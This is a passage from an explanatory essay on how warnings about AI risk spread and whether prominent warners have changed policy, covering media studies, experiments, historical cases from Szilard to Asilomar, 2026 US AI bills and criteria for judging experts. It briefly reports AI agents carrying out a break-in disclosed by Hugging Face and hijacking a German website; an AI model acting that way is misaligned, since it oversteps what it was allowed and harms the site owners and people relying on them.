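Luck may account for some of the rest. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so more of them repeat it. In a related process, an information cascade, people reasonably set aside their own doubts because so many others seem convinced. A small early advantage, such as one popular account sharing a post, can then give one of two nearly identical warnings a much larger reach. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more reliable than Sharma or Leike. However, a listener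 who heard the same warning from twenty friends could easily mistake it for twenty independent opinions.

### Whom journalists quote

Journalists decide which warners most people hear. CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients, examined 6,006 articles about AI that leading news outlets in 45 countries and territories published from January to June 2026, and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. Sanchis (2026) reports in *Perceptions of AI* that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators journalists quoted, but survey respondents ranked them among the least trusted sources of information on AI and academics as the most trusted. Altman and Musk got the most attention of any individuals.

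This helps explain how people can know about a warning mainly from speakers they distrust. It may also make a founder's warning more newsworthy, since chief executives were the source of the most positive coverage of AI and a pessimistic executive stands out. Kreps and Kriner's experiments on virus models similarly found that criticism had more influence when it came from an unexpected side.

CARMA's data also bear on the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi could test only on individuals. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential policy agendas already make documented harms harder to see. In the press, at least, extinction was not crowding out much in early 2026. The four leading themes were AI's productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner,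 and an international arms race. Coverage of risks had shifted from the loss of human oversight, which dominated in 2025, to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analysis ends in June, so it cannot show whether September's warnings reversed this pattern.

Sanchis attributes Anthropic's growing prominence over the same months to its clash with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. The company had talked about safety for years, but Sanchis thinks the message took hold only then because the company was acting on what it said. Some people in Slingshot's study agreed. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and some thought the government's retaliation proved the company right. A sacrifice can evidently impress people, but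 the admiration was not widespread. Amodei's net rating a month later was −33, and in August three-quarters of young adults distrusted him.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether a warning causes people to change their views, because researchers choose at random who reads it. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same across groups.

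The handful of headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The evidence that headlines about existential threats don't distract from present harms is slightly more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger third study found no such drop, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent sign of distraction. Participants read the headlines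 and answered the questions in the same survey, so the studies don't show how long any effect lasted. The experiment varied only the subject of the headlines, not who issued the warning.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker. Some of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet. The text was either favourable (AI saves energy) or unfavourable (AI uses as much energy as whole nations). A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved that rating.

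| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that a text's content moved participants' responses by 20 to 30 points on a 200-point range, while the speaker moved them by 2 at most. The speaker made a detectable difference to only one outcome, a preference for refrigerators with AI features. The unfavourable text discussed only energy and emissions, but it also lowered participants' view of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points and raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5.

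That result is only weak evidence against the idea that the speaker matters, because the two speakers were very alike. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both texts relied on the same expertise, and neither speaker had anything to gain. Hovland and Weiss found a large effect when they compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. A founder and a university professor probably fall between those two cases, since they may know equally much about AI but only the founder profits from it. Most participants also knew little about AI's energy use, so the text gave them new information. Someone who has heard for three years that AI could kill everyone learns much less from hearing it again, whoever the speaker is.

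In April 2026, researchers showed 635 Chinese adults an imitation post from the social network Weibo that described a risk of AI. The post appeared to come from AI itself, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and they rated their trust in AI both before and after reading. Zhang (2026) released the raw answers that June in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, without reporting the results. Each of the 12 versions had only about 53 readers, so the study could detect large differences between speakers but would probably miss small ones.

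Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction can mobilise people, even when experts support them. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that nobody has experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

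A ranking shows only which messages people prefer, so the extinction messages could rank last and still move some readers. The test also included no prominent speakers. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI and needs to choose its themes, so the researchers had a practical reason to prefer whichever theme won. Slingshot's study supports their finding on jobs. When its researchers quoted an unnamed AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, 48% of respondents expressed fear or firm opposition, and many talked about their own work and households.

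In September 2026, a warning of extinction drew more attention than any previous warning about AI. This contradicts part of the argument, because it shows that people don't always turn away from the subject of death. But agreement with such warnings was broad well before then, and it had seldom led to action. In an earlier survey of five countries by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among important problems.

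Some people did act in September. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems and is funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals in two days, including one of $40,000. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent friends a clip of Coxon's CNN interview and urged them to use AI less. She told the *Journal* that a few agreed with her and others thought she was "the weird friend".

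## Have warnings from prominent people changed policy?

Officials can fund, restrict or ban a technology, whereas Patrece Lucas could only send a video clip to her friends. Prominent people can often reach officials directly. But officials also respond to disasters, voters and their own parties, so a law that follows a warning may have other causes.

### How a warner's standing can matter

A good reputation can get a warner access, since a president's staff will read a letter from a famous scientist and probably ignore the same letter from a stranger. It can also protect politicians who already want to act, because they can present a risky decision as expert advice. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. In early December 2026 he told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say nobody can control the technology, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia,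 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A prominent person's warning can put a subject on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. A famous person can get a problem recognised but usually has less influence over the other two.

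Prominence also gives opponents a target. Few people can follow an argument about toxicology or AI, but everyone understands an accusation against a person.

Governments sometimes act without a warning from a famous person. IPS Journal attributes Germany's decision to close its nuclear power plants to public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Anyone who credits a policy to a famous person's warning therefore has to rule out a visible incident and the interests of voters or parties as the cause. The relevant evidence is whether the policy was under way before the warning, whether officials cited the person, and whether they did what the person asked.

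### Einstein and Szilard, 1939 and 1945

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Few American officials knew his name, so he asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in person on 11 October, six weeks after Germany invaded Poland. Roosevelt called for action, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later.

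Einstein's name on a 1939 letter to Roosevelt got the physicists access to the government and its attention, but little money. The committee set up in response approved $6,000 for materials. The effort grew much larger only after British scientists calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took that result to Roosevelt. The United States entered the war two months later, and the army took over the project in 1942. The programme was secret, so public opinion played no part. The war and the British calculation explain the decision to build the bomb better than the letter does, although the letter probably led the work to start earlier.

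Szilard tried again in 1945. Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction, but Roosevelt died before seeing Szilard. In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published the surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard was better known to officials by then and knew far more about the bomb than in 1939, when they had listened to him and his advice suited a government preparing for war. But he was now asking the government to hold back a weapon on which it had spent some $2 billion.

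### Oppenheimer, 1949 to 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer, America's most famous nuclear physicist, had much better access than Szilard. He chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, and that visible incident outweighed the committee's advice. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

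Oppenheimer's opponents then attacked his character. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, which he needed to see secret documents and advise on them. A board heard the case in April and May 1954. It considered his left-wing friendships of the 1930s, which the army had known about when it hired him, as well as a false story he had told security officers during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. A day before his consulting contract ran out, the commission agreed by four votes to one, citing "fundamental defects" in his character.

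The hearing kept Oppenheimer from advising the government on later decisions, but it did not change the decision on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had already tested in 1952. Party politics helps explain the timing, because President Dwight Eisenhower's administration feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for communists in government, would take up the case. Oppenheimer kept much of his standing among scientists, hundreds of whom protested, and he went on running a research institute in Princeton. His opponents could exclude him without making the public or his colleagues distrust him, because they needed only a majority of five commissioners.

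### Rachel Carson, 1962 to 1972

The *New Yorker* printed long extracts from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and the book came out in September. On 29 August, when a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy about the long-term effects of pesticides, he said that officials were already looking into the subject, particularly since Carson's book. Carson had left the US Fish and Wildlife Service ten years earlier and made her living from her books, so she had no clearance or government post to lose.

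Chemical companies attacked *Silent Spring* and its author, Rachel Carson. Velsicol, a pesticide maker, threatened her publisher with legal action. Monsanto published a parody about a year without pesticides, and Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at American Cyanamid, said that following her teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. Other critics called her hysterical or pointed out that she had no doctorate.

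In May 1963 the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of leading scientists, published a report on pesticides. It recommended that the government aim to eliminate long-lasting toxic pesticides, and acknowledged that people had generally been unaware of the danger before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The attacks on Carson mattered less after that, because officials could cite the committee instead.

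Carson's book is the clearest early example of a warning setting the agenda, since the president and his advisers both mentioned it. But the public was ready to listen. In July 1962 newspapers had reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The government also did not ban most uses of DDT, the best-known pesticide in the book, until 1972, almost ten years later. By then Carson had been dead for eight years, environmental groups had sued repeatedly, and the environment had become a mass political cause. Her credibility explains the government's 1963 study of pesticides much better than it explains the ban.

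### Asilomar, 1975

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that their own work would create dangerous microbes by accident. In July of that year a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that grew stricter with the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines.

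The warners' credibility explains more in the case of recombinant DNA than in any of the other cases. There had been no accident, few voters knew about the research, and neither party had a stake in it. The scientists who gave the warning had also postponed their own experiments, which was evidence that they were sincere. But the NIH could impose the rules on the laboratories it funded without waiting for Congress, and the scientists preferred rules that they had helped to write. When members of Congress proposed binding laws in 1977, many biologists, who were by then less worried, lobbied against them, and none passed.

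The NIH set safety rules for recombinant DNA research by attaching conditions to its grants. No agency can do the same for frontier AI through grant conditions alone, because the companies developing it pay for their own research.

### From the Senate to Bletchley Park, 2023

People who warned about AI quickly gained access to policymakers. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Later that month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in London, and two weeks after that he announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

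The warnings are the most likely reason that catastrophe was on the agenda, since nothing catastrophic had happened and no large group of voters was asking for a summit on the subject. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, which may explain why he was so receptive. Other policy that year had a different cause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the European Union hurried to adapt its planned AI Act to generative models, which produce text and images. ChatGPT's success had made that necessary, with or without warnings of extinction.

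The warnings about AI led to little binding policy in the United States. Congress passed no AI licensing law. President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. International meetings have since turned from safety to investment and adoption, according to CSIS. The federal government has also opposed state rules for frontier AI. The people who gave the warnings had persuaded particular leaders, and much of the effect ended when those leaders left office.

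### California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could also have held them liable for harm. The bill applied only to the largest models, and one researcher told TIME that it would not have covered any system then in existence.

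The bill divided prominent people in AI. In August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. The other two signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill. Its opponents included Yann LeCun; Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection helped start the boom in neural networks.

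Critics attacked the bill's supporters for their associations. Several groups behind the bill had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has devoted much of both to preventing AI catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of these groups with "EA just doing EA things". His reply accused them of having one-sided knowledge and did not address what the bill required.

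The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not say the warnings were wrong. He objected that the bill covered only large models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could hold back innovation. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also thought it could burden the state's leading AI companies.

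Newsom could have cited a famous scientist for either decision, since there were Turing Award winners on both sides, so the warners' credibility cannot have settled the matter. Supporters had no disaster to cite as evidence. The sponsors claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, but few people were likely to base their vote on the issue. Much of the state's largest industry and several of its leading Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, according to another Los Angeles Times (2024) report. The evidence favours economic and party interests as the explanation for Newsom's decision, though his stated objections may also have been sincere.

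Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to help the state design better rules. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which lacks SB 1047's liability rules. It is unknown whether SB 53 would have passed without the campaign for SB 1047.

### The breach and the bills of summer 2026

Supporters of regulation could cite a break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 and for which OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. That day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing AI models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two more bills followed two days later. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to publish safety plans and undergo outside reviews.

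Most of the FRONTIER Act predates the breach, although its timing makes it look like a response. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in a commentary that Trahan backed the draft because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced that spring. Anthropic had a commercial interest, but its announcement concerned something the model could already do, which is easier to check than a forecast.

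The strongest evidence that a warning led to a bill comes from the petition that employees signed in July. In August Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides' office wrote in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill "responds directly" to the petition, though it also cited the breach. The employees had asked for help building tools to slow AI development, but the bill would only have the government measure how well AI systems can do AI research.

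Congress did not hurry in response to the warnings or the breach. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until 14 September, although news had just broken that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The next day, two representatives announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House had one week of work left before it broke for the November midterm elections.

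### "Hoax" and accord

Trump responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. The same day, Vice-President JD Vance said he suspected the companies of a Trojan horse. The administration's two reasons for ignoring the founders were incompatible, because Trump thought they were asking for their own ruin and Vance thought they were seeking an advantage.

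Trump could hear from executives on both sides. Altman had met him the week before, and on the day of the "hoax" post Trump telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a podcast recording. The two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. Trump sided with Huang, whose view suited his policy of letting the industry grow.

Fifteen days later the White House produced an agreement with the companies. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger for years. He had discussed AI regulation with Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then approached Huang and sent other executives a draft, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed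 the agreement with Trump on 29 September.

Under the accord, companies promise internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, some of these measures may one day become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had said he would never stifle AI's growth. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates, including 31 December for hiring an auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

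Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace. He got a weak form of outside evaluation, but none of the steps above would slow development. The warnings probably helped bring about the meeting, since AP describes its aim as addressing Americans' fears about the technology. But the president was five weeks from an election and had reason to address those fears anyway, given the breach and the anger over data centres. The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed to the meeting. The origin of the text is clearer, as its first draft came from an executive who had not joined the call to slow down.

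### The midterm campaign

Amodei also tried to influence policy with money, which does not depend on people believing him. Public First, a campaign group that he and others funded, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter AI rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener. Leading the Future, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others fund to promote lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These win rates (59% and 85%) are weak evidence of which group was more effective, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats.

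The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it is uncertain whether AI as an issue helped them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters cannot always explain their choices well, and because the poll combined the two issues, it may have counted people who were angry about data centres raising electricity bills but did not care about superintelligence. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won partly by campaigning on data centres.

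Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, even though their president had called the danger a hoax. Candidates could reasonably conclude that they could not predict how a founder would spend his money from his public warning.

### Three bills and no law

By 4 December, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

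| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

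The SAFE AI Act has the clearest link to the warners because it was the first bill to deal directly with "pacing", a term and proposal that came from them. The employees used the term in July and Amodei in September. Nobody seems to have proposed pacing in response to the breach alone, which led instead to bills on testing, shutdown and tracking agents. The warners therefore seem to have influenced what Congress considered, though most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

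Party interest explains other changes better. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state laws on AI safety, and the November version lets more protective ones stand. Obernolte, who had wanted to override state laws, has not signed on to the new version. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Democrats would narrow the override because their majorities left them less need to compromise. Earlier that year in Utah, a Republican's AI safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

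Opponents of regulation can lose credibility too. In November, Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and said he had not known of any such link. Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. Like the attack on Oppenheimer, her argument relied on one man's character, but it was directed at someone who had been reassuring the public. Huang's private life does not affect whether AI is dangerous, though it may be relevant to how closely the government should watch his chip sales to China.

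Warnings also made it easier to call for tougher rules. On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar, who along with Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

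AP found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill, and at least 259 of the 435 House members. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of each house, so its supporters will need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

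## How should a non-expert judge a warner?

Most members of Congress who will vote on these bills are not experts on AI, and neither are the voters who elected them, so they have to decide which experts to believe. Socrates raises a similar problem in one of Plato's dialogues, where he asks whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Since 2001, two philosophers and a pair of former White House officials have proposed practical tests.

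### When the speaker is evidence

Critical-thinking courses often teach that it is a fallacy to accept a claim because an authority made it, or to reject one because of who made it. Mark Battersby argues that this advice suited an age when priests claimed authority over questions of fact, but people now learn most of what they know from sources they trust. People know even their own birth dates only from a parent or a certificate.

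Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks readers to imagine sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. They have some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. It would not be a fallacy to stop believing the speaker at that point.

Facts about a speaker matter when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. An argument that listeners can check is equally good whoever makes it. For example, anyone can read Anthropic's draft bill to see whether it overrides state laws, and Dario Amodei's motives don't change what it means. But when he describes what Anthropic's unpublished tests found, listeners have only his word, so his honesty and his shares in the company are relevant. A fact about the speaker must also affect how much more likely they would be to give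 the warning if it were true than if it were false. A career in machine learning does affect this, but an irritating manner does not.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues for giving experts less weight. He cites evidence that they fall for much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are hardly better than chance. This is a serious objection to trusting anyone's forecast about superintelligence, but a much weaker one to trusting an engineer's report of what a model did last week. Listeners therefore need evidence that an expert is good at the kind of judgement in question.

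### Choosing between two experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts contradict each other and the novice cannot settle the question alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one expert answers the other's points | Fluent speakers seem better informed than they are |
| Agreement of other experts | Whether others reached the same conclusion | Some of them may only be repeating it |
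| Assessments by other experts, including degrees and prizes | Whether people who know the field think the expert competent | A whole field can share a bias |
| Interests and biases | Who has a reason to deceive, or to be deceived | Often both experts have one |
| Past record | Who was right before the answer was known | Novices can seldom find out |

A novice can learn from an argument between experts without understanding it. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. As evidence that interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.

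The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks past records may be novices' best evidence of which experts to trust, although it is not obvious how they could check answers in a field they do not understand. He answers that a question can be too hard for ordinary people at one time and easy at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see for themselves. Once an expert has proved reliable in this way, novices also have some reason to trust the people that expert trained or recommends.

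The most useful evidence is also the hardest to get, and no track record can exist for predictions of human extinction. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up on the question, because answering it will not reliably take people from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman claims less than this objection assumes. He calls his conclusion mixed, offers no algorithm, and holds only that novices can sometimes do better than trust blindly. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* offers policymakers similar questions to ask. It concedes that none is free of problems, but suggests that asking them systematically could make non-experts less passive in using expert advice.

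### Criteria for ordinary citizens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily judge what scientists say about global warming. Her first criterion is expertise, on which she ranks laypeople lowest, followed by scientists from other fields, people trained in the field, those who publish in it regularly, and its leaders, such as winners of major prizes.

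Anderson's second criterion is honesty. Evidence against it includes money from people with a stake in the conclusion, fabricated data, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third is responsibility, which means submitting work to other scientists, sharing data and answering objections. She imagines an evolution denier who says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that connects four-legged land animals to whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered.

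The last criterion is consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to accept a conclusion once the great majority of trustworthy experts agree on it, even if a few dissent, and to suspend judgement until then.

Critics object that this takes much more than a school education and a web search. To find out whether a consensus exists, a person must know which journals matter and how to read reviews of a specialist literature, and a new danger may not have a literature yet. Scientists can do some of this work for the public, which partly answers the objection. Anderson herself recommends relying on reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences.

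AI presents a further difficulty because experts disagree about it and Congress cannot wait for them to agree. Someone who is undecided about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is not assuming that it won't, and can still support a precaution whose burden is small compared with the expected loss.

### Questions for a warning that others ignore

Richard Clarke was the White House's chief counter-terrorism adviser before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and R. P. Eddy also worked on the National Security Council. For their 2017 book *Warnings* they studied experts who had foreseen disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and been ignored. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From the cases they drew 24 factors in four groups, which Clarke summarised for Big Think. They amount to these questions:

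- **The warner:** Is this a recognised expert who works from data, has not predicted disasters before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm?
- **The warning:** Is the event so large, complex or unprecedented that people would rather not believe it?
- **The decision-makers:** Is somebody clearly responsible, and can they understand the evidence? Would acting disrupt their own plans?
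- **The critics:** Do they show that the data are wrong, or do they just dismiss the warning? Is anyone paying them?

Clarke illustrates a decision-maker's failure with Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts, but the lawyers he spoke to did not understand them.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, objects that true and mistaken warnings look too much alike for these questions to separate them. The reviewer applied the questions to the Madoff case. The warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the method would have given a correct warning fairly low priority.

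Much of the problem is that Clarke and Eddy looked mainly at warnings that came true, which cannot show how often mistaken warners have the same qualities. If 90% of correct warners rely on data but 60% of mistaken ones do too, relying on data multiplies the odds that a warner is correct by only 1.5. A reader of *Cultivating Cassandras*, the Clarke article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, pointed out that someone could predict an economic collapse for every major city in the world and be right about a few. Several of the questions also help explain why officials ignore warnings but do not help judge whether the warnings are true, since an agency in which nobody is responsible will neglect good and bad warnings alike.

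One reply is that the questions were never meant as a formula. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy rely on an analyst's judgement of the factors. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* describes a talk in which Clarke said that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. This test distinguishes between warners better than expertise or conviction does, because someone with weak evidence has more to fear from making the offer.

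AI companies could pass this test for claims about what their models do now by letting outsiders repeat the experiments. The test is harder to apply to claims about future systems. Critics of the climate scientist James Hansen told Clarke that his forecast of a rapid rise in sea level was not properly scientific. Hansen replied that to test it by experiment he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly.

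### Experts outside their field

All of these tests give weight to expertise, so it matters where a person's expertise ends. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for diseases including the common cold. Medical trials did not support his claims. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another without the necessary evidence or skills.

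Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI could cause human extinction is one such question, because the answer depends on machine learning, computer security, economics and international politics. Nobody is expert in all of these fields, whether they warn the public or reassure it.

Ballantyne considers three excuses for judging a question that also falls under fields outside one's own. A person might say that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. They might claim to have conclusive evidence from their own field, but then it is hard to explain why informed people still disagree. Or they might say that their skills carry over, but psychologists have found that skills often don't. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street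 could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

Physicists who speak about AI usually rely on the third excuse, that their skills transfer to the new field. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His mathematical training is useful in machine learning, but it does not help him predict how governments would react to a pause. He has since done machine learning research, one of the remedies Ballantyne recommends.

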